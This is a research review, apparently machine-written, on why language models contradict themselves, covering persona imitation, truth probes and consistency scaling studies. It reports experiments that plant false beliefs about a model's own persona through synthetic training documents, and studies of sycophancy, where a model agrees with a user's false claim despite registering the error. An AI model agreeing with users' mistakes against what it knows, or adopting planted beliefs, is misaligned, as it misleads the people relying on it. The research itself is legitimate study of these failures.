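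For ordinary role-play, these results fit the mixture-of-speakers explanation. A model that says the aether exists when playing Darwin, but denies it as an assistant, contradicts itself despite having the correct answer. The explanation is less clear with more intensive training. After Open Character Training, the model also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that a model that contradicts itself across contexts may have adopted different beliefs instead of pretending. If so, the correct answer could gradually disappear from the activations even though a speaker, rather than a lack of ability, caused the error.

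### Teaching a model what its own character gets wrong

All these speakers differ from the character that a chat model normally plays. The 2026 research note *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests whether a model would copy mistakes attributed to that character. One hypothesis is that the model predicts what the character Qwen3 would say, including its errors. The other is that the model uses everything it knows to pursue what Qwen3 cares about, such as being helpful.

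The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 invented documents saying that Qwen3 believes a claim even though it is false. None of the documents showed Qwen3 stating the claim. They then asked eight questions about what Qwen3 believes and eight whose answers depended on the claim itself. In different prompts, they told the model that it was Qwen3, told it that it was Claude, asked it to role-play as Qwen3, or gave it no identity. If training had simply taught the model that the claim was true, the model should have repeated the claim whatever name it was given.

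The model stated one harmless falsehood, that lipoic acid does not help a certain enzyme work, more often when answering as Qwen3 than when answering as Claude or with no name. It stated this falsehood most often when asked to role-play. It stated dangerous falsehoods, such as one about when a toxic nickel compound can form, much less often. A model that only predicted Qwen3's answers should have repeated both kinds of falsehood.

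Two claims were exceptions. The model hardly adopted a harmless claim about haemoglobin under any name. After it was given documents saying that Qwen3 thinks the Great Wall of China is visible from space, it repeated the myth as often when told it was Claude as when told it was Qwen3. That myth is so common that the model may have associated it with many speakers before the experiment.

When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the model's answers attributed the false belief to Qwen3 but did not assert it as true. This result is weak evidence against imitation because the prompts held at most 30,000 tokens of documents, whereas training used about 20 million, and because it is odd for a user to send a chatbot many documents about its own mistakes.

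Another experiment tested whether the model would withhold facts that its character should not know. The researchers taught it facts from 2025 and also that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. When asked about those facts, it declined to answer because of the date 5% of the time as Qwen3, 2% as Claude and 17% when told to role-play as Qwen3. So it mostly used the facts it had been taught, even when its character should not have known them.

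The researchers call their findings a negative result because they had thought much stronger imitation plausible. Even the moderate effect may come from the model treating the name in the prompt as an instruction. Reasoning before answering also weakened the effect. The false belief appeared within 500 training steps without written reasoning, but the model took more than 3,000 steps to reach the same score when it reasoned first. The researchers did not probe the activations, so the evidence that the model retained the correct answer is that it gave that answer more often under another name.

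### What a truth probe may detect instead of truth

Most true statements in a probe's training data are also widely believed, and most false ones sound odd. A probe could therefore learn to detect what people commonly say rather than what is true. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reviews this objection and a related one, that a probe may detect what someone mentioned in the text believes.

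In the historical study, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on the scale from false to true after fine-tuning, which had contributed only 0.05 of that. They therefore scored about 0.38 before any role-play, well above typical falsehoods, probably because a claim like "light travels through the aether" sounds more plausible than an ordinary false statement. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a probe trained to separate what a character believed from what the character rejected pointed in a direction almost unrelated to the truth probe's. This suggests that the truth probe was not simply detecting the character's opinions, but it could still have been detecting general plausibility.

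The objection matters less for Bob's sums. If a probe scores the correct sum higher because it is more familiar, the model still holds information that distinguishes right from wrong. But a popular myth is more familiar than the truth, so a probe that detects familiarity would score the myth as true, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model lacks the correct answer.

Probes can also rely on even more superficial features. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In some early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, these probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind but had an AUROC near 0 on statements containing "not". They had learned something about the form of the sentence, a problem that disappeared in the middle layers.

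Harder statements caused a different failure. Poulis and colleagues added steps, such as counting how many of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on an easier two-city version scored only 0.57 on the five-city task, while a probe trained on the five-city task itself scored 0.82. The model did encode the answer, but in a different form from the one the first probe was trained to detect. If the researchers had tried only the first probe, they might have mistaken its low score for a lack of ability in the model.

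Mallen and colleagues' probes worked on harder questions, which seems to conflict with this result. But their hard questions mostly involved larger numbers or lesser-known facts, while Poulis and colleagues' involved more steps. A model may use the same kind of computation for an obscure city as for a famous one, but to count five cities it has to keep track of intermediate results. A probe trained on easy questions is therefore most useful when the hard ones require the same kind of computation. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

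### Truth readings that follow the role

The strongest evidence against a fixed truth probe comes from long conversations. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* examines Gemma 3 27B's internal representations during the chakra conversation and another about the model's own consciousness. The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give wrong answers. After a few exchanges, an ordinary probe scored the false answers as the factual ones. They then added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data so that it would score answers correctly under this prompt.

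Even the improved probe failed in the two conversations. On questions about the topic under discussion, it began to score answers it had first rated false above those it had first rated true. Its scores on unrelated science questions stayed roughly the same. The change was largest in the 27-billion-parameter model, smaller in a 12-billion one, and slight in a 4-billion one. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect, perhaps because the model was only telling a story rather than taking a position as itself.

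In one conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's readings switched as the model took each side. If the first switch had erased the model's original answer, the reading's return a turn later would be hard to explain. The switching therefore fits a change of speaker better than a loss of knowledge. But it also means that a probe trained under one speaker may reflect another speaker's view, which a truth probe should not do.

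Several differences between the studies could explain why Sturgeon and colleagues found only small shifts under role-play. Their statements were mostly about settled facts, whereas questions about a model's consciousness have no agreed answer. They used a different model, and their prompts described a character but didn't follow a long conversation in which the model had already stated a position. They also placed each statement in the user's turn, while the conversation study examined the model's own replies. That last difference probably matters least, because they got similar results when they moved the statements to the model's turn. Testing the same statements with a short role prompt and after a long conversation would show which of the other differences matters.

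Context can also shift a probe's reading without involving any speaker. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) finds that adding context changes truth directions in a consistent way that depends on the layer. Schouten and colleagues placed relevant and irrelevant sentences before a statement and compared their effects. In Llama 2 7B, when the probes were trained without such sentences, an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters often moved the reading about as much as a relevant sentence. Training the probes with relevant sentences in place reduced the problem. Sturgeon and colleagues checked for this with the biographical prompts and found that neutral facts did not reproduce the effect of a character's biography.

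### Whether the model uses the truth it encodes

To test whether a model uses what a probe finds, researchers have to change the activations and see what else changes. Schouten and colleagues moved a model's representation of one statement along the truth direction, from true towards false. The probability their probes gave to statements that followed from it fell by up to about ten percentage points. The model therefore used this information to some extent when it processed later statements.

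In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that some directions in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B separated true statements from false ones in only one subject, such as logic, while others did so across many. Pushing the activations along a subject's own direction made the model more confident in correct answers, but pushing them along a general direction made it slightly worse. The probe that generalises best may therefore detect something the model does not use when it answers.

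Their probes trained on ordinary truths did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together worked on these cases too, so the information needed to tell true from false was present in the model.

A model's agreement with a user's mistake is a useful case because nobody planted the error in the model. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for the attention heads involved in this behavior in 12 open models. The heads that responded most to a user's mistake were largely the same ones that responded to a false statement on its own. When Pandey silenced these shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, the model's rate of agreement with users' false beliefs rose from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy at judging facts barely changed, going from 69% to 70%.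 The shared heads apparently helped the model act on the error, while its ability to judge facts depended on other parts of the model.

The evidence is less clear for other models. Qwen3 8B scored 50% on true/false items both before and after Pandey silenced the heads. Guessing would give the same score, so accuracy could hardly have fallen. In models with 70 billion parameters, silencing the heads no longer had a clear effect, perhaps because other heads could perform the same function. For those models, Pandey relied on other interventions, and one raised agreement in Llama 3.3 70B by 27 percentage points.

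The findings of Pandey and of Ying's team conflict less than they seem to. The same heads can respond to both kinds of falsehood but write the result in different directions, so a probe trained on one direction will miss the other. Both studies suggest that a model can register a mistake and still agree with it. Agreeing with a user is not quite the same as answering as a different speaker, because a model could learn to agree with users without imitating anyone.

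The experiments with named speakers have the opposite limitation. They vary the speaker clearly, but researchers trained Bob's errors and Qwen3's supposed beliefs into the models and told the models to be Darwin. Testing a base model that repeats a myth after a conspiracy theorist's answers and rejects it after ordinary trivia would be closer to everyday contradictions. Researchers could train a probe on the model's answers to trivia and apply it when the model repeats the myth. They would first have to check that the probe scores little-known truths above popular myths. They would also need obscure questions that the model gets wrong after every prompt. If the probe detected the correct answer when the model repeated myths but not when it got the obscure questions wrong, the experiment would have distinguished a change of speaker from a lack of knowledge in the same model.

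## How contradictions vary with problem difficulty and model size

If contradictions come from a lack of ability, they should become rarer as models grow. This is hard to test because the same questions are easier for a larger model, so any trend with size is partly a trend with difficulty.

In the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. Suppose a small model has an ability of −2 and a large one has an ability of 2, and that whenever a model gets a given question wrong, it gives the same wrong answer. The table shows how often two samples from the same model would conflict.

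| Model | Easy question (−2) | Medium question (0) | Hard question (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 21% | 4% |
| Large | 4% | 21% | 50% |

Averaged over the three questions, both models contradict themselves in about 25% of pairs, even though the small one is right 21% of the time and the large one 79%. The small model seldom contradicts itself on the hard question because it nearly always gives the same wrong answer. An experimenter who used only easy questions would find that larger models are more consistent, and one who used only hard questions would find the opposite, but neither result would be due to a mixture of speakers.

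### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

The most detailed attempt to control for difficulty is *The Hot Mess of AI*. Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether capable AI systems fail by doing the same wrong thing every time or by doing different things on different attempts. They used a standard way of splitting up error from statistics:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

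Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how far its individual answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually estimate the two by training many models. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and varied the prompt and the random seed. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, over a set of questions $i$:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

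Suppose two models each answer a four-option question 30 times and are right six times. One gives the same wrong answer in the other 24 samples, while the other gives each of the three wrong answers eight times. Both have an average error of 1.6 on the Brier score, which squares the distance between the model's answer and the correct one. The variance is 0.32 for the first model and 0.75 for the second. Dividing variance by error gives an error-incoherence of 20% for the first and 47% for the second. The study's main graphs use a version of error-incoherence based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between probability distributions, and the researchers report the same general pattern with the Brier score.

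To study the effect of model size, the researchers tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on 5,700 questions from MMLU. Each model answered every question 30 times, three times with each of ten sets of example questions. The researchers sorted the questions into equal-sized groups by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them. All the models were less accurate on the questions that took longer, so reasoning length was a reasonable stand-in for difficulty.

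Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their error-incoherence also fell with size on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. On the hardest questions, an equal or larger share of the larger models' remaining error therefore came from variation between samples.

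How the researchers grouped the questions may have contributed to this. A model may reason for a long time about a question because it is wavering between answers. If so, the hardest group contains the questions on which the 32-billion-parameter model in particular wavers, which would raise its error-incoherence relative to the smaller models'. Reasoning lengths were correlated across the sizes, which limits the problem, but measuring difficulty with a model outside the comparison would avoid it.

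Reasoning length had a clearer effect than model size. Error-incoherence rose with average reasoning length for Qwen3 and three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini). On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the curves for the different sizes of Qwen3 nearly coincided. Hägele and colleagues did the research in summer 2025, so these models are no longer recent.

To check that difficulty alone did not cause the rise, the researchers split each question's samples at the median reasoning length. The longer half had higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support more, whichever model writes it. The difference would then come from the questions, which the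 experiment cannot rule out.

Averaging o4-mini's answers on GPQA reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, but did not change bias.

In one experiment, the researchers trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. All the training data came from this program, so the models had no mixture of speakers to imitate. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so error-incoherence rose with size. The models always chose the most likely token, so the variance came from the different starting points and not from random sampling. Because error-incoherence rose with size even with one speaker, the similar trend on hard questions is not evidence for a mixture of speakers.

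The experiments on MMLU and GPQA also provide little evidence about speakers, because they varied the random seed and the example questions but not the apparent author. The examples came from the benchmark itself, and no prompt suggested an author who was unusually good or bad at answering. The measured variance therefore includes both disagreement within a single speaker and any changes of speaker that happened without a cue. A first check would be to separate the variance between the ten sets of examples from the variance among the three samples for each set. But answers could differ between sets because of the examples' wording or content as well as the speaker they suggest.

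### Objections to the study

RobertM (2026) argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the results on size are mixed at best. For Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five difficulty groups and rose slightly in the hardest. RobertM regarded the upward slopes for Qwen3 as noise, and also objected that the measure doesn't account for how often a model is wrong. A model that hardly ever errs counts as very incoherent if its few errors vary, and a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent.

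Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, replied that error-incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of its three main settings. One is the experiment with the mathematical function. The other is a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, famous people and institutions by intelligence and coherence, which has little bearing on whether a model contradicts itself. He agrees that the relationship is mixed in the third setting, the language-model questions. His more cautious conclusion, that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less incoherent, fits the evidence well.

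Part of the dispute was about the word "incoherence", which Hägele and colleagues originally used for their measure and which readers took to mean muddled thinking in general. In a reply under RobertM's post, a member of the team suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise description of what they had studied. The team member also mentioned a question they had not studied, whether errors within a single transcript are correlated, as the mixture explanation predicts.

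The measure also depends on accuracy in a way that could produce the opposite trends for easy and hard questions. Suppose a question has only one tempting wrong answer and the model is right with probability $p$. With the Brier score, the variance is $2p(1-p)$ and the total error is $2(1-p)$, so

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{2p(1-p)}{2(1-p)} = p$$

On such a question, error-incoherence equals the model's accuracy. A model whose accuracy rises from 10% to 50% on a hard question becomes five times as incoherent by this measure, although it makes far fewer errors.

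On a set of easy questions, improvement can have the opposite effect. If a small model is right 80% of the time on nine questions and never on a tenth, its error-incoherence is 51%. A larger model that is right 98% of the time on the nine, but still never on the tenth, has an error-incoherence of 15%, because most of its remaining error comes from one repeated mistake. These figures are exact only for the Brier score, but ordinary improvement could make error-incoherence fall on easy questions and rise on hard ones without any change in how the model reasons or whom it imitates.

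*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that the total combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of what it read early in a long task, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and still choose badly. The post proposes restating the lost information just before the decision, and prompting the model to look for more, to see which failures disappear. It reports no results, but the same approach could be used for contradictions. If a reminder of who is supposed to be answering removed a contradiction, and an equally long reminder about something else did not, the model had probably drifted to another speaker.

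### Size trends that disagree

Other studies of consistency across model sizes have reached different conclusions, partly because they measure different things. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3 on paraphrased questions, always taking the most likely token. The table shows how often the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all the wordings. SimpleQA contains obscure factual questions, GSM8K school word problems, and MATH-500 harder mathematics.

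| Parameters | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1% | 21.9% | 17.7% | 23.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 21.8% | 23.1% | 11.4% | 11.9% |
| 4 billion | 20.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 7.3% |
| 8 billion | 16.3% | 15.7% | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| 14 billion | 16.3% | 11.7% | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| 32 billion | 15.0% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 6.2% |

Consistency mostly improves with size, although the 14-billion-parameter model does slightly better than the largest one on three of the four sets. The smallest model looks the most consistent on SimpleQA, where it answered none of the original questions correctly.

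The scoring explains this oddity. On the factual questions, Faghih and colleagues labelled each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and compared the labels. So a model that gave a different wrong birthplace for every wording would count as perfectly consistent, while one that named a wrong birthplace once and then declined to answer would count as inconsistent, even though it had not contradicted itself. When the researchers counted different wrong numbers separately on the mathematics problems, they found variation that the simpler labels had missed.

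Their other results resemble the Rasch example. Models of medium ability had the largest gap between the number of questions they got right in at least one wording and the number they got right in every wording. Weak models mostly failed whatever the wording, and strong ones mostly succeeded.

Some of the remaining inconsistency may come from the paraphrases. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and judged that 92–98% of the rewordings, depending on the dataset, asked exactly the same thing as the original. A few altered questions could account for much of a 4% mismatch rate. Some of the paraphrases also deliberately varied in tone, which could act as a weak speaker cue. If these changed the answers more than neutral rewordings did, and in a direction that matched the apparent author's skill, that would suggest a change of speaker. The main results combine both kinds of paraphrase,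 so they don't show whether this happened.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. They asked each question with the same wording every time, and took the model's most likely answer and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. On science and trivia questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

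A model can produce more self-consistent errors by assigning higher probability to the same wrong answers. Suppose a question has two possible one-word answers and a small model gives the wrong one a probability of 70%. At a temperature of 0.5, all 15 samples will be wrong about 8% of the time. If a larger model gives the same wrong answer a probability of 90%, all 15 will be wrong about 83% of the time, so its error is far more likely to count as self-consistent. Larger models also correctly answer some questions that smaller ones get wrong, so the number of self-consistent errors can stay the same even if the errors themselves change.

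Tan and colleagues suggest that the errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data, which would fit imitation, or from biases introduced in later training, but they don't settle which. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. If common misconceptions caused most of these errors, the overlap would probably be larger, because the same misconceptions should appear in both models' training text.

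Tan and colleagues' probes suggest that Qwen2.5 7B lacked some of the information needed to detect its self-consistent errors, as expected from a capability deficit. On science questions, a probe on its activations distinguished its correct answers from these errors with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.89 for inconsistent errors. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B's activations as it read the smaller model's answers reached 0.87 on the self-consistent errors, so the larger model apparently had some information that the smaller one lacked. But the first probe was still far better than chance, so the smaller model had some information about which answers were wrong.

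Logical consistency can even appear to get worse with size. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested base models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters on linked statements. For example, if a golden retriever is a dog, then it is a mammal. They estimated how plausible the model found each statement from the probability of its last word, adjusted for how many other words could plausibly fit. If $P_1$ is the plausibility of the specific statement and $P_2$ that of the broader one, the probability that the implication holds is

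$$P(\text{implication}) = 1 - P_1(1-P_2)$$

A model passes if this is above 75%, which is the value when both statements have a plausibility of 50%. The pass rate fell from 79.7% for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 45.2% for the largest one tested, which has 12 billion parameters. On a test that linked three statements, the pass rate fell from 81.0% to 40.4%. Larger Llama 3 and Qwen3 models also generally did worse than smaller ones.

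However, a model can pass this test by giving both statements a low plausibility. If both have a plausibility of 20%, the implication scores 84%. A larger model that gives "dog" a plausibility of 90% and "mammal" 60% scores only 64% and fails, even though it rates both true statements above 50%. The smallest Gemma model gave the broader word the higher probability in 65% of examples, and the largest did so in 30%. Larger models may just be better at predicting that people usually write "dog". That would be a kind of imitation, but it wouldn't require speakers who disagree, and it wouldn't necessarily make the model's answers contradict each other.

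Richardson and colleagues also warn that the result does not show that larger models reason worse. In another test, they checked whether models assigned a word different plausibility in a statement and in its negation. Pass rates were low and showed no clear trend with model size.

An older study, *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024), avoided the problem with implications by counting only cases in which the model accepted the premises. Models that agreed that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird had to say whether blackbirds have wings. In some model families, larger models were somewhat more coherent, but there was no clear overall trend. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model was no more coherent after instruction training. This is slight evidence against the idea that post-training removes contradictions by settling on one speaker, although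 different speakers would probably give mostly the same answers to questions about blackbirds.

Greater consistency may not make a model safer to rely on. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether ten leading models applied 491 concepts the same way when producing an example and when later judging it. In a clinical test with physician-confirmed mistakes, the more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes. Ten models are too few to establish why, but a model that consistently applies a mistaken idea of a concept will also approve its own mistakes.

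### Contradictions on easy problems

Models also contradict themselves on problems that look easy. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to compare every ordered pair of items in a set, for example by saying which of two artworks came first or where one American city lies relative to another. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, no timeline can fit its answers. The researchers used a simple rule to sort the items into the order that best fitted the answers, then counted the answers that conflicted with that order.

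DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.1–9.5% on the three sets of dates, where lower is better, and GPT-4o scored 1.1–13.7%. Models with 7 to 16 billion parameters scored 23–84%. Size did not predict the score well among the open models. Llama 3 8B was more consistent on dates than a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Qwen3 235B scored about 75% on cities. These models also differ in family and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

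A very high score may come from a simple habit, such as answering "before" to every question. A model that does this contradicts itself on every pair and scores 100%. The researchers also noticed that many models mishandled negative longitudes, such as −82 and −91. To contradict themselves this way, the models must have made the mistake only some of the time, because a model that always got the comparison backwards would produce a mirror image of the map, which is wrong but consistent.

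The best evidence for a lack of ability comes from a test that used a fictional map. Lin, Tao and colleagues described the positions of its points in three ways and asked about the same relationships each time. Here they counted wrong answers, since the description determined the right ones. GPT-4o made no errors when given coordinates, got about 4–5% wrong when given each point's position relative to a central one, and got about 72% wrong when given only each point's position relative to the previous one. o4-mini, a later and smaller model, got at most 3.2% wrong with any description.

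A change of speaker probably does not explain these results. Nobody had written about the fictional map, so the training text could not contain authors who disagreed about it. There is also no obvious reason why a chain of distances should suggest an author who cannot add, though the descriptions could in principle suggest authors of different skill. The chain requires more steps, and GPT-4o apparently could not carry them out reliably.

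The researchers also gave the models ten facts about an 11-person family and asked them to work out the other relationships. Error rates ranged from 2.0% for o4-mini to 84.3% for the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. DeepSeek-R1 described the same person as one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother. Such mistakes plausibly come from trouble keeping track of each person's sex and position in the tree rather than from authors with different beliefs, because the prompt contained everything the models needed.

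A model's failure on an easy problem is more surprising if it can solve a harder version. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?*, GPT-4 and human annotators produced harder versions of 732 easy problems in mathematics, programming and following instructions. In one easy problem, the model must count the bedrooms in two houses with three bedrooms each. In the harder version, every bedroom has two windows and the model must count the windows. If a model answers 12 windows but five bedrooms, it contradicts itself. In the programming tasks, a model that fails the easier problem may have unreliable skill without contradicting itself.

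The researchers estimated how likely a model was to solve the easy problem $a_i$, given that it had solved the hard one $b_i$:

$$\text{consistency score} = \frac{\sum_i P(a_i)P(b_i)}{\sum_i P(b_i)}$$

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average consistency score, 92.2%. Scores rose with size within families. The Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 65.5%, 71.1% and 79.8%. These models are now old, but such a rise would be hard to interpret in newer ones too, because the score can rise when a more capable model solves more easy problems. It is the model's average accuracy on the easy problems, with more weight given to those whose harder versions it can solve. In mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo's consistency score was 96.8%, almost the same as its 96.2% accuracy on the easy problems.

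Yang and colleagues traced some of GPT-4's failures to irrelevant details and misread questions. The model could have answered as a more careless person in those samples, but their test provides no evidence of this. Asking several questions in each document would help check, because a careless speaker's failures should cluster in some documents.

Twenty questions is easy in a different way, because the player who chooses the item has nothing to work out and only has to stick to that choice. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned the game that Shanahan and colleagues had described into an experiment. A model received a list of ten numbers or ten objects, secretly chose one, and answered another model's yes/no questions about it. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model which item it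 had chosen. The game then continued in the original conversation, where the model saw neither that question nor its own reply.

GPT-4o changed its stated choice in 43% of turns when choosing a number and in 23% when choosing an object. It did so at least once in every game, and the other models did little better. The researchers set the temperature to zero except for some reasoning models that did not allow it, so random sampling does not explain most of these changes. GPT-4o's yes/no answers never contradicted each other, but DeepSeek-V3.1's did in 81% of the games with numbers. More reasoning did not reliably help. With reasoning turned on, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its number more often but its object less often.

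How often a model changed its choice was only partly related to how often its answers contradicted each other. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B to keep its probabilities for the ten numbers close to their starting values. This reduced the share of turns in which it changed its choice from 37% to 14%, but its yes/no answers still contradicted each other in every game. Another kind of training reduced the share of games with contradictory answers to 14%, but the model still changed its choice in 32% of turns.

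The player who chose 4 and the player who chose 7 have the same beliefs and skill, so a cue to a more competent speaker would not tell the model which number to choose. One could still describe them as different characters, much as Shanahan and colleagues do. The models kept to their choice when the conversation stated it. The simplest explanation is that they had no settled answer and worked out a new one from the conversation each time. This could be called a lack of memory, but not a lack of the knowledge needed to answer correctly.

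### What each explanation predicts for size

If models contradict themselves because they lack ability, larger models should do so less often, except on questions so hard that small models keep giving the same wrong answer. If the cause is instead that models imitate a mixture of speakers, larger models should imitate each speaker more accurately, including the speaker's mistakes. Contradictions between answers in the voice of the same speaker should then become rarer, but the total number of contradictions may not fall.

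In the earlier example, two samples conflicted 49.5% of the time, whether they came from one unsure speaker or from an equal mixture of an expert and a novice. If the unsure speaker is right 90% of the time in a larger model, only 18% of pairs conflict. In the mixture, the larger model might make the expert right 99% of the time and the novice right only 5% of the time, because it reproduces the novice's misconception more faithfully. If both speakers keep equal weight, 49.9% of pairs still conflict. Differences between the speakers account for nearly nine tenths of that conflict, up from about two thirds.

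But a larger model may also be better at choosing a speaker who suits the question, or its post-training may favour the expert more strongly. If the expert's weight rises to 90%, the mixture is right 89.6% of the time and 18.6% of its pairs conflict. The single-speaker model gives almost the same figures, so an experimenter who only repeated the question could not tell which explanation was right. The rising consistency that Faghih and colleagues found therefore fits both explanations. Most paraphrases also leave the apparent author unchanged, so if larger models keep to one speaker more reliably, they will look more consistent even if they can still answer as a novice.

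A novice cue would distinguish the large mixture from the model with a single speaker. If the cue gave the novice a weight of 90%, the mixture's accuracy would fall to 14%, while the single-speaker model's would stay at 90%.

Few experiments have varied the speaker along with model size or problem difficulty. The gap between the code Codex wrote after correct examples and after buggy ones grew with model size. Larger GPT-3 models repeated more misconceptions, but they were not tested with a second prompt at each size to vary the speaker. Mallen and colleagues varied the speaker and the difficulty of the questions, but they had trained the mistakes into their models.

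Hägele and colleagues' design could be adapted to test all three at once. Half the sets of example questions would include a competent person's answers and half a novice's, all on subjects unrelated to the test questions. If larger models' answers to hard questions varied mainly between the two kinds of examples, a mixture of speakers would explain much of the remaining variance. If they varied just as much within each kind, unreliable reasoning or sensitivity to wording would be likelier causes.
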